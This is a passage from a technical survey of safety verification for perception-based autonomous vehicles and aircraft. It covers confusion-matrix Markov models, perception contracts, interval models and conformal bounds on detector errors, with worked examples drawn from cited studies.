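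A car that starts at speed 10 has just enough road to stop, so it has to slow down in all ten steps. In the first nine, mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm, because the car slows down either way. Only the last step needs the right label. The probability of stopping is

(12/15)⁹ · (10/15) ≈ 0.089

The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. A calculation that uses only the classifier's overall accuracy of two in three, and counts every mistake as fatal, gives 0.017. The consequences of an error depend on which label the classifier mistakes for which, and on what the controller does with the wrong label.

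Developers usually summarize a detector by its recall, the share of real pedestrians it reports, and its precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other. When Badithela and colleagues varied the two, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when nothing was there, which their specification forbids. They conclude that maximizing either number cannot satisfy all the requirements.

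Another drawback of precision is that it depends on how common pedestrians are in the test set. The detector in the first table has a precision of 95 per cent if half the images contain a pedestrian and 15 per cent if one in a hundred does. Building a Markov chain requires the probability of an estimate given the truth, whereas precision is the probability of the truth given an estimate. *EPSM* (2025), a paper on safety metrics for perception, argues that the usual metrics also ignore an object's type and speed.

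Object detectors raise another problem, because one image can contain many objects. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, propose a proposition-labelled confusion matrix, which replaces object classes with the atomic propositions that the planner uses. Suppose a test set has 90 images with ten pedestrians each, all of them detected, and ten images with a single pedestrian, whom the detector misses. The detector misses 10 of 910 pedestrians, or 1.1 per cent. But the planner only uses whether a pedestrian is ahead, and the detector gets that wrong in 10 per cent of the images. The error rate per object can also be the higher of the two. A detector that finds nine out of ten people in every crowd misses 10 per cent of pedestrians but is always right that a pedestrian is ahead.

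Badithela and colleagues also make the matrix depend on distance, because detectors perform worse on faraway objects. A single matrix averaged over distance can overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on the car's speed. Suppose a car gets three looks at an object as it approaches, with miss rates of 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.1. If misses are independent, a slow car that can use all three looks has a 0.0001 probability of missing the object every time, but using the average rate would give 0.001. A fast car that has to brake at the first look has a 0.25 probability of missing the object, but using the average rate would give 0.1.

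### Working backwards from the specification

One can also start from the required probability of safety and calculate how good the detector has to be. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Given one contract for the whole system and one for the controller, the tool computes their quotient, a specification for the detector. Any detector that meets this specification will, together with the controller, meet the system's contract.

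Their example is again a car approaching a crossing, at a distance d between 1 and 10. Let P be the probability that the car behaves correctly towards a pedestrian, and let TP be the detector's true-positive rate for pedestrians, which is the same as recall. The system contract requires

P ≥ 0.99 · (1 − 0.1d)

For the controller, Incer and colleagues computed P with a Markov chain for a range of confusion matrices and fitted a straight line below the results:

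P ≥ 1.58 · TP − 0.622, provided TP ≥ 0.6

The system's requirement follows if the right-hand side of the second line is at least as large as that of the first. Solving for TP gives the detector's contract:

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d and TP ≥ 0.6

| Distance d | Required probability of correct behaviour | Required true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 |

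The requirement on the detector is only as sensible as the requirement on the system. At the far end, the system contract requires nothing, and the floor of 0.6 is there only because the controller's line starts at that value.

The quotient is exact algebra, but the controller's line comes from a sample of matrices, so an unsampled matrix could lie below it. The tool's first version handles only linear inequalities, so Incer and colleagues use a line where the true relation is curved. Mitra and colleagues point out that such a contract tolerates occasional errors, including some that lead to violations, which makes it easier to meet than a perception contract.

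### The taxiing aeroplane

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the method to the taxiing aeroplane and its network, TaxiNet. They sorted the true and estimated values for 11,108 labelled images into five positions (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and three headings. When the aeroplane was pointing straight ahead, the network's estimate was straight ahead in 67.5 per cent of the images, left in 30.4 per cent and right in 2.1 per cent. The estimate was correct in 95.7 per cent of the images where the aeroplane was turned left, but in only 51.6 per cent of those where it was turned right.

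With a simple controller and a discrete model of the aeroplane's motion, these matrices give a Markov chain. The two bad events are again leaving the taxiway and turning too far from its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues present the probabilities as curves, but their published matrices and code are enough to work out the values for a short run. For an aeroplane that starts on the line and makes three moves, almost the entire risk of leaving the taxiway comes from one sequence of events:

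1. The estimates make the controller turn right although the aeroplane is centred and straight. This has probability 0.266, and the usual reason is the false report of a left turn.
2. The aeroplane is now on the right and pointing right, but the controller goes straight, with probability 0.199. This takes it to the far right.
3. The controller goes straight again, with probability 0.172, and the aeroplane leaves the taxiway.

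The product is 0.0091, and all other sequences together add less than 0.0001. The risk of turning too far is 0.017. Both probabilities are high for three moves and grow with the length of the run.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. From a separate set of 5,554 images, they extracted rules about neuron activity in the network's last layers. The network had made a large error on every image in that set that matched a rule. If a new image matches a rule, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9 per cent of the 11,108 images. The network identified the heading correctly for 76 per cent of the remaining images, up from 70, and the position for 66 per cent, up from 62.

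| Three moves from the centre line | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 0.017 | 0.008 |

These modest gains in accuracy roughly halve both risks. A violation takes several errors in a row, so the error probabilities multiply, and each one is now smaller.

This model may greatly understate the chance of an abort because it treats failures in successive images as independent. Each new image fails the check with probability 0.179, so the calculated probability of an abort, which takes ten failures in a row, is about 3 in 100 million. But images taken moments apart from the same spot show nearly the same scene. If low sun causes the first failure, it will probably cause the next nine as well, so the chance of an abort could be close to 18 per cent.

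The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues accounted for this with a tool called FACT, which treats each transition probability as an unknown, derives a formula for the probability of a violation in terms of them, and uses the image counts to compute a confidence interval for the result. This is much slower than ordinary model checking with PRISM. FACT could not get beyond three moves within two hours, whereas PRISM handled a horizon ten times as long in under a tenth of a second.

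To get even that far, they had to delete every transition that did not occur in the data. For instance, the network never classified a left turn as a right turn in 2,101 images, so the model treats that error as impossible, although the data are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They could compare results with and without such transitions in only one case, an even shorter run, and there keeping the transitions hardly changed the interval.

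The intervals cover only sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent samples from the conditions of use and that those conditions do not change. For simplicity, they also treat errors in position and heading as independent, although one bad image could easily cause both. A joint matrix over all 15 combinations would remove this last assumption but leave fewer images per row.

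### Interval models

One can also put intervals into the model instead of computing one for the final result. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which several actions may be available in a state, each with its own transition probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that picks the actions. In an interval Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are known only to lie within given intervals. A model checker then computes the lowest and highest probability that a formula holds, over all schedulers and all transition probabilities that the intervals permit.

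In the example of the three looks, suppose we know only that the miss rate lies between 0.07 and 0.14, which is roughly what 30 misses in 300 images would establish. If misses are independent, the probability of failure lies between 0.07³ and 0.14³, or about 0.0003 and 0.0027, so a twofold uncertainty in the miss rate becomes an eightfold uncertainty in the probability of failure.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use these models to obtain bounds that err on the safe side. They call a perception model conservative if its intervals contain the detector's true probabilities. A system model is conservative if the lowest probability of safety it gives is no higher than the true one. They build the perception model in three steps:

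1. Divide the states into bins, for example by distance to the obstacle.
2. For each bin, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate. This is a standard confidence interval for a proportion, and it is never narrower than its stated confidence requires. To have confidence 1 − α in all n bins at once, give each bin confidence 1 − α/n, by the union bound.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the whole dataset. Measure how much the curve changes across each bin, and extend the bin's interval by that amount at both ends.

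The last step is necessary because an interval from step 2 covers only the average detection rate in the bin, but the rate at a particular distance can be higher or lower. In their synthetic test, the probability of detecting an obstacle d metres away is

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1·(d − 35)))

The true rate falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40. Suppose the data for that bin give an interval from 0.46 to 0.54, which excludes the true rate at both ends of the bin. The curve changes by 0.24 across the bin, so step 3 extends the interval by 0.24 on each side, giving 0.22 to 0.78. The new interval covers all the true rates but is more than twice as wide as it needs to be. With bins one metre wide, the curve changes by at most 0.025 across each bin, but each bin has only a tenth of the images, which makes the intervals from step 2 wider.

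The controller and the dynamics need similar care, since a car in a given bin may be anywhere within it. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore let the scheduler pick any next bin that the car could reach from some position in the current one. In the taxiing study, by contrast, each move leads from one cell to exactly one other.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − α, the true probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values given by the combined model. The proof assumes that the extension in step 3 is at least as large as the true change in detection rate across the bin. Nobody knows the true change for a real detector, and the extension comes from a fitted curve. If a detector fails at about 33 metres because of a reflection that appears only there, a smooth curve will hardly show the failure. They say the assumption largely held in their experiments and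 leave its theory to future work.

Their test system must stay more than 5 metres from a stationary obstacle, and it brakes only while the detector reports the obstacle. Using the driving simulator CARLA and the object detector YOLO11, they collected 181,000 labelled images from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true probability of safety between 0.30 and 0.38 with 95 per cent confidence.

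| Method | Did its bounds contain the true probability of safety in CARLA? |
|---|---|
| Full method | At every bin width |
| Without step 3 | Only with small bins |
| Measured rates without confidence intervals | Never |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve alone | Not with small bins |

The method that used the measured rates directly is essentially that of Badithela and colleagues, so its failure is a reason for caution about putting a confusion matrix straight into a Markov chain.

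The full method gives loose bounds. Cleaveland and colleagues describe them as quite conservative for larger bins, and a wide interval may be too vague to base a decision on. In the synthetic test, they tried shrinking the extension in step 3. At 70 per cent of its full size, the bounds still contained the true value, so some of the width was unnecessary in that test. However, the proof does not cover the smaller extension, and for a real detector one would not know in advance how much the extension could safely be shrunk. Better estimates of how the detection rate varies within a bin seem a safer way to tighten the bounds.

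### When errors persist across frames

All the models so far let the chance of an error depend only on the current abstract state, such as the distance bin or the aeroplane's cell. In reality, taking pictures faster would mostly repeat the earlier misses, so these models overstate how much it reduces risk. Under their assumption, doubling the number of looks from three to six would lower the risk from 0.001 to 0.000001, and enough looks would make a car as safe as one likes.

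One can test the assumption on recorded runs by comparing, among frames in the same state, the miss rate after a miss with the overall miss rate. If the first is clearly higher, the state leaves out something that affects the miss rate. The test needs frames in their original order, so a shuffled set of test images won't work.

Call the miss rate after a miss q. If the overall rate stays at 0.1, the car in the example fails with probability 0.1 · q²:

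| Miss rate after a miss (q) | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 1 (one cause for all three) | 0.1 |

The simplest remedy is therefore to add the detector's previous output to the state and measure two miss rates instead of one. The model remains a Markov chain, so the same tools can check it. Measuring these rates requires data from consecutive frames, and the model is wrong if misses depend on anything before the previous frame.

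A cause that lasts for the whole approach can go into the state directly. Suppose glare affects 5 per cent of approaches and raises the miss rate to 0.9, while in the others it is about 0.058, so that the average is again 0.1. If misses are independent once the condition is fixed, the risk is

0.05 · 0.9³ + 0.95 · 0.058³ ≈ 0.037

This is 37 times the figure from the pooled matrix, and nearly all of it comes from the approaches with glare. The calculation requires a separate confusion matrix for each condition, and it works only for conditions that someone has thought of and labelled.

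Interval models can cover persistent errors too, but only if the intervals are wide enough. The model checker can use the highest permitted miss rate at every step when it computes the worst case, whatever happened before, so the bound holds if the miss rate stays within the interval even after earlier misses. The interval from 0.07 to 0.14 fails this condition when q is 0.5. Raising the upper end to 0.5 restores the bound but gives a risk of up to 0.125, five times the true value, because the higher rate then applies to the first look as well. Adding the last answer to the state gives a more precise bound.

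Dependence also affects the intervals, because the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes independent observations. The 181,000 images in the CARLA study came from 500 approaches, so each 5-metre bin contains roughly nine images from each approach. If those nine nearly always give the same result, a bin has closer to 500 independent observations than 4,300, and its interval should be about three times as wide. The braking runs offer some reassurance, because the bounds held under whatever dependence the simulator produces between misses. But the bounds were so wide that they might have held even if the intervals were considerably too narrow.

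Another approach drops the probabilities and limits how errors may cluster. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for software-controlled machines, describes a safety proof that relies on an (m, k)-firm bound, which allows at most k missing measurements in any window of m. If the detector misses at most two of any three consecutive looks, the car in the example always stops, however the misses are related. The bound is in effect a perception contract over a sequence of frames. It suits missing measurements better than missed pedestrians, because a controller can detect that a measurement is missing and slow down, but it cannot distinguish a missed pedestrian from a clear road.

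Such explicit assumptions seem to be rare. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* finds that published analyses often don't explicitly state how the reliability of perception is connected to the safety of the system.

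## Conformal bounds on the errors of detectors and estimators

A Markov chain of perception errors can badly understate the risk of a run if errors persist longer than the model allows. Conformal prediction needs no model of how errors arise. It uses errors on labelled data to compute an error bound that holds for new data with a chosen probability. Treating a whole run as a single observation allows the errors within it to depend on each other in any way.

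### The basic bound

Suppose we have recorded a perception module's errors on N calibration images, such as the distances between a vehicle's estimated and true positions in its lane. Let α be the chance of failure we are willing to accept. The bound q is the k-th smallest of these errors, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new error r then satisfies

Pr(r ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

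To see why, sort the calibration errors and the new error into a single list. If all N + 1 errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the N + 1 places. It is at most q when it is in one of the first k places, which has probability k/(N + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. (Ties only make r ≤ q more likely.)

With 99 images and α = 0.1, for example, the bound is the 90th smallest error. If k is larger than N, there is no finite bound. For α = 0.05, this happens with fewer than 19 images. With 19, the bound is the largest error in the sample.

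The proof works for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the errors on successive frames of one drive usually aren't. If a vehicle is drifting towards the edge of its lane, where LaneNet is less accurate, the latest error is more likely than the earlier ones to be the largest. The network must also not have been trained on the calibration images, because its errors on them would be smaller than on new images.

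### Coverage on average and in a particular state

The probability 1 − α is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that for one fixed calibration set, the true coverage can be higher or lower and follows a beta distribution. With 19 images and α = 0.05, the bound covers less than 90 per cent of new errors if all 19 calibration errors come from the lowest 90 per cent of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. With 1,999 images, the true coverage is usually between 94 and 96 per cent.

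The average over new cases matters more for safety. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle spends 97 per cent of its time near the centre, where the position error is always below 0.2 metres, and 3 per cent at the edge, where it is always above 1 metre. A 95 per cent bound calibrated on a large sample of these states will be below 0.2 metres. It holds 97 per cent of the time but never at the edge, where a valid bound matters most. Statisticians call coverage averaged over all cases marginal coverage, and coverage in a given state conditional coverage.

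Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, cite a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. One can still choose groups in advance, such as weather conditions or parts of the lane, and calibrate each group separately, provided each has enough data.

### Enlarging a detector's boxes

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, and conformal prediction can enlarge the box so that it contains the whole object with a chosen probability. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a camera-based landing system for aircraft. One network draws a box around the runway, and a second looks for the runway's corners inside the box. The system then computes the aircraft's position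 from the corners, and this estimate becomes unreliable if the box cuts off too many of them.

For each calibration image, Zouzou and colleagues measured how far the runway extended past each side of the predicted box. They computed a separate conformal bound for each side, with a failure probability of α/4, and moved that side outwards by its bound. By the union bound, the runway then extends past any of the four sides with probability at most α. The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fixed share of the box's width and height. (One could also bound the largest of the four overhangs. This avoids dividing α by four but gives every side the same margin.)

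Zouzou and colleagues set α to 0.3, so the target was for 70 per cent of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway. For two detectors and both kinds of margin, 73.9 to 77.1 per cent did. The sides moved outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average, and the boxes became 11 to 16 per cent larger in each direction. Before the boxes were enlarged, the detectors scored 97 and 98 per cent on average precision, a standard measure that requires only sufficient overlap. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1 per cent. Enlarging the boxes raised the scores to between 53 and 57 per cent.

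About a quarter of the enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway, and a smaller α would require larger boxes. The guarantee also applies only to the box and does not bound the error in the corners or in the aircraft's position, which the controller uses.

### Objects that the detector misses

Adding margins to a detector's boxes does not help with objects the detector misses. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians, and the enlarged boxes contain 57 of those 60. Coverage among matched boxes is 95 per cent, but 43 of the 100 pedestrians are not fully inside a box of their own. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, find this limitation in two earlier conformal detectors, whose guarantees cover only objects that the detector has found.

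Conformal risk control includes the misses by calibrating the detector's confidence threshold τ. For calibration image i, let Lᵢ(τ) be the fraction of objects that have no matching detection with a confidence of at least τ. Lowering τ keeps more detections, so it can only reduce this loss. The method chooses the highest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + … + L_N(τ) + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is the worst possible loss on the new image. If the images are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new image is at most α. To prove this, let τ* be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all N + 1 images is at most α, which we could find if we knew the new image's loss. Every image has the same expected loss at τ*, so the new image's expected loss there is at most α. The actual rule uses the worst possible loss for the new image, so its threshold is no higher than τ*, and lowering the threshold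 never increases the loss.

With 99 images and α = 0.2, the calibration losses may add up to at most 19, an average of 19.2 per cent. If the detector produces no box for some objects even at the lowest threshold, a small α may be impossible to achieve. The guarantee limits only the average loss. An average loss of 20 per cent could mean that the detector misses one object in five in every image, or every object in one image out of five.

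### Thresholds, margins and classes together

Andéol and colleagues extend risk control to three settings. They choose the confidence threshold first, then a margin for the boxes and a set of possible classes for each object. The last two settings depend on a threshold chosen from the same data, which breaks the symmetry that the proof relies on. They therefore calibrate the margins with a slightly higher threshold than the one they deploy, so the deployed detector keeps at least as many boxes as were kept during calibration.

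The losses in the first step only count boxes, so ten boxes around parked cars would satisfy them in an image of ten pedestrians. The second step accounts for misses by matching every real object to its nearest remaining box and checking whether the enlarged box covers the object. A missed pedestrian usually counts as uncovered. However, several objects can be matched to the same box, so a box around a neighbouring car can also cover the pedestrian if its margin is wide enough.

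Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They allowed a 10 per cent risk in total, half of it for position and half for class. The measured risks were within their limits apart from small excesses that could be due to sampling, but the results were not always useful. The following are the best results for a detector called DETR with four ways of matching objects to boxes:

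| Matching by | Boxes per image | Enlargement in each direction | Classes per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 26.4 | 29.1 times | 46.8 |
| Position | 26.4 | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| Class | 26.4 | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| Position and class | 26.4 | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

Matching by position gives tight boxes, but each has a list of 44 possible classes. The best enlargement, a factor of 1.06, also depends on a weaker requirement that lets a box leave out a small part of the object. When the box had to contain the whole object, the best factor was 1.58. The enlargement also varies with the detector. With a total risk of 20 per cent and whole objects required, DETR's boxes grew by a factor of 1.3 and YOLOv8's by 3.9.

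### False alarms and the weather

None of these guarantees limits false alarms. Andéol and colleagues explain that risk control requires a loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold increases, and precision can rise or fall.

Taylor and colleagues measured how many false alarms a detector produces when its misses are limited. They left a YOLOv8 detector unchanged and set α to 0.2. They tested it on real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed 18.8 to 19.4 per cent of objects in each condition and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

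On a second dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought misses back within the limit but raised false alarms to between 43 and 117 per image. A car that braked for every false alarm could hardly drive, and the guarantee would still allow it to miss one object in five on average. Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably detect fog.

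They propose letting the user choose the exchange rate instead. Suppose avoiding one miss is worth λ false alarms, and a detection is real with probability p. Keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. One should therefore keep it when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

For λ = 9, the rule keeps every detection with a probability of at least 0.1. It does not by itself limit the miss rate, and it requires accurate probabilities. Taylor and colleagues plan to restore a limit by applying risk control to λ.

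### From single images to whole runs

A guarantee for one random image does not cover a whole run, and the errors within a run are not exchangeable. One can instead calibrate on complete runs, which are exchangeable if they start independently from the same distribution and use the same controller under the same conditions.

The simplest way is to compute a separate bound for each time step and combine them by the union bound. For 100 steps and a total failure probability of 0.05, each step's bound may fail with probability 0.0005. A finite bound requires at least 1,999 calibration trajectories. With exactly that number, the bound for each step is the largest error at that step in the calibration data.

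Alternatively, one can give each trajectory a single score, its largest error over all 100 steps. The basic bound applies directly to these scores, so 19 trajectories are enough for a finite bound. It covers the whole trajectory, even if one bad frame is usually followed by nine more. But the bound is the same at every step, so a few difficult steps make it large throughout.

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by weighting the steps. If Rₜ is the error at step t, the score of a trajectory is

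R = max(a₁R₁, …, a_T R_T)

with positive weights that add up to 1. If C is the conformal bound on R, then with probability at least 1 − α every error Rₜ is at most C/aₜ. Suppose errors reach 0.1 metres at the first of two steps and 1 metre at the second. An unweighted score gives a bound of 1 metre for both. Weights of 10/11 and 1/11 make both weighted errors reach about 0.09, and dividing by the weights gives bounds of 0.1 metres and 1 metre.

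The weights are chosen to minimize C on one set of trajectories, and C is then calibrated on another. Separate sets are needed because weights fitted to the calibration trajectories would suit them better than a new trajectory. Finding the best weights is hard because the optimization involves a quantile of many maxima, but a linear complementarity program, which needs no binary variables, provably has the same optimal value.

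Cleaveland and colleagues developed this method for forecasts of pedestrian paths and aircraft altitude, where errors usually grow further into the future. Perception errors often depend more on where the system is than on the time. Suppose a LiDAR (a laser scanner) gives poor readings at a corner, which a car reaches between steps 20 and 35 depending on where it started. A bound that depends on time must be large for all 16 steps, whereas one that depends on the state need only be large at the corner.

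### Bounds that depend on the state

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, develop this idea into a verification method. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), covered only a simulated car in a valley. The bounds come from three steps:

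1. Divide the state space into M regions and give each region i a failure probability αᵢ, so that these add up to at most α.
2. For every calibration run that visits region i, record the largest perception error during its time there.
3. Compute the conformal bound ηᵢ from these scores, using αᵢ in place of α.

Let H(x) be the bound for the region that contains state x. By the union bound, the chance that an error exceeds its region's bound at any time in the run is at most α. If α = 0.05 is split equally among seven regions, 139 runs through each region are enough for finite bounds.

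H is a perception contract that permits any estimate within H(x) of the ground truth. Its statistical guarantee suits the safety proof better than the share of conforming estimates that Li and colleagues measured for their landing aircraft, because even a high share can leave several violations in a single landing. The score used for H is the largest error in a visit, so 1 − α is the probability that every estimate in a run conforms.

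Geng and colleagues use regions with straight edges parallel to the axes and choose the cuts with a genetic algorithm. It minimizes the sum, over all regions, of

wᵢ · ηᵢ · (the sum of γᵗ over all recorded points in region i)

where wᵢ is the number of recorded points in the region, t is the time step of each point, and γ is slightly below 1. A large bound therefore costs more in regions that the system visits often, and more early in a run, because early uncertainty grows as the analysis continues.

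The algorithm starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and refills the population by mixing pairs of survivors and randomly changing some of their cuts. It can also vary the failure probability αᵢ of each region. A larger αᵢ helps in a region with a few very large errors because the bound can leave out more of them, while a smaller αᵢ can be enough where the errors are uniform. In the experiments, varying the probabilities reduced the reachable sets by at most 3.5 per cent compared with equal shares. A poor search makes the bounds looser, but they remain valid as long as the final calibration uses new runs.

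### Carrying the bounds through the loop

The verification tool, Verisig, then computes reachable sets on the assumption that every error stays within H. It represents each set by Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, sin θ lies within 0.021 of θ for angles of up to 0.5 radians, so θ and the interval from −0.021 to 0.021 form a Taylor model of the sine. The polynomial preserves the relation between variables, which plain interval arithmetic loses. At each step, Verisig adds an interval from −ηᵢ to ηᵢ to the estimate.

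If a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the tool has to continue with each region's bound separately. The controller can also create branches. The racing car in the second experiment always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of an estimate. Whenever that sign is uncertain, the tool must follow both cases, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

Geng and colleagues therefore merge branches when their number exceeds a chosen maximum. They compute a bounding box for each branch and group boxes with nearby midpoints. For each group, they average the Taylor models and widen the remainder interval until the result contains every member. Merging only adds states, so the result is still a valid reachable set, but it may include states that the system cannot reach.

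### A mountain car and a racing car

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must first back up one hill to gain enough speed for the other. A network estimates its position from images of 400 by 600 pixels. Geng and colleagues blurred the images to make them differ from the training data, but the calibration images were blurred in the same way, as exchangeability requires. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The target was 95 per cent. The table adds up the widths of the reachable sets over all steps:

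| Bounds | Total width | Largest width | Verification time | Test runs entirely within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions, equal shares of α | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| 4 regions, equal shares of α | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| 2 regions, equal shares of α | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| Time-weighted, best of four | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by 21 per cent compared with the best time-weighted bounds, but verification took five times as long. With only two or three regions, the reachable sets were larger than with time-weighted bounds, so the method needs a fairly fine division.

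The second test used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 LiDAR readings. A network and a particle filter estimate the car's heading and its distance from a reference path. The test used 4,000 runs of 50 steps each, with 1,000 for choosing regions, 1,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

| Bounds | Total reachable area | Verified distance from the walls | Verification time | Test runs entirely within bounds |
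|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 regions, varied shares of α | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 hours | 97.5% |
| 8 regions, varied shares of α | 2.469 m² | 21.12 cm | 211 hours | 97.4% |
| Time-weighted, weights from 200 runs | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 196 hours | 94.6% |
| Time-weighted, weights from 300 runs | 2.479 m² | 19.99 cm | 198 hours | 94.7% |

Geng and colleagues describe their reachable sets as significantly smaller in both tests, but in this one the best area is only half a per cent smaller. Of the 12 state-dependent versions they tried, one beat the best time-weighted area and one equalled it. The gain in verified distance is about a centimetre. The comparison somewhat understates the advantage of the state-dependent bounds, because they hold in more of the test runs, and a method that failed as often as its 5 per cent limit allows could have tighter bounds.

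Merging branches made a larger difference. With at most 25 branches per step, verifying the nine-region version took 49 hours and guaranteed only that the car would stay at least 9 centimetres from the walls. A limit of 100 branches raised the time to 109 hours and the guaranteed distance to 20.95 centimetres. A limit of 500 raised the time to 336 hours but did not increase the distance, because the car passes closest to the wall before the number of branches becomes large.

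### What the 95 per cent covers

The guarantee applies to one run of fixed length, here 90 or 50 steps. If the starting state is drawn from the calibration distribution, and the controller, sensor and environment produce errors as they did in calibration, then with probability at least 1 − α the true state is in the computed reachable set at every step. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability. A run may still be safe if an error exceeds its bound.

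Geng and colleagues treat only the starting state and the sequence of errors as random in their theorem, and assume that H already has the required coverage. But the calibration runs are random too, and conformal prediction provides that coverage only on average over calibration sets. With 1,500 calibration runs, a single 95 per cent bound has true coverage between about 93.9 and 96.1 per cent for most calibration sets. Anyone who needs at least 95 per cent coverage from the particular set they collected should calibrate with a slightly smaller α.

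The guarantee is also an average over starting states, whereas an ordinary reachability proof covers each one. If the car starts from a certain spot in 2 per cent of runs and the errors in those runs always exceed the bound, the 95 per cent guarantee can still hold.

Dividing the state space does not weaken the trajectory-wide confidence, provided the regional failure probabilities add up to α. If one calibrated each of seven regions at 95 per cent instead, up to 35 per cent of runs could violate some bound, or about 30 per cent if violations in different regions were independent. The trajectory-wide confidence also holds when some runs skip a region, because that region's bound fails in at most a share αᵢ of the runs that visit it, and therefore in at most that share of all runs.

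The order of the steps matters more. Four cuts in one direction and three in the other divide the racing track into 20 boxes, but the data cover only nine of them. Geng and colleagues merge each empty box with the neighbour that has the lowest error bound. Merging before the final calibration is harmless, because any errors in the empty box then count towards the neighbour's score. If the merging happens afterwards, a new run could enter a box that the calibration didn't cover. For any given box, the chance that all 1,000 calibration runs miss it and a new run then enters it is at most 1 in 1,001. For 11 empty boxes, this could add up to 1.1 percentage points to the permitted 5%. Similarly, calibrating a dozen versions and then keeping the one with the smallest reachable sets favours bounds that came out low by chance, so the chosen version should be checked on new runs.

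The test results are consistent with this analysis. For the mountain car, between 94.7 and 96.1 per cent of runs stayed within the state-dependent bounds, depending on the version. Five of the 12 versions were slightly below 95 per cent, but differences of this size are expected with 2,000 test runs and 1,500 calibration runs. For the racing car, the share was between 96.6 and 97.7 per cent. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess over 95 per cent to the union bound, which counts a run twice if it violates the bounds in two regions.

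## Verifying through a model of the camera

Conformal bounds, like contracts and confusion matrices, come from running the perception module on labelled images. They do not depend on how the network works or on how a camera turns a scene into pixels. Another approach is to model the camera by writing down or training a function from states to images, then join this function to the network and verify the two together.

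Let I(x, z) be the image that the model produces for state x, where z stands for whatever else affects the image, such as the light. With N for the perception network, the closed loop becomes

x' = f(x, g(N(I(x, z))))

Every function on the right-hand side now has a formula. The inputs are a state and a few values of z instead of thousands of pixels, so a verifier can bound the next state over a small box of states and a box Z of permitted z values. Repeating this step gives reachable sets. The result holds for every image that the model can produce from Z, and it applies to the real vehicle only as far as those images match the camera's.

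### Images from a trained generator

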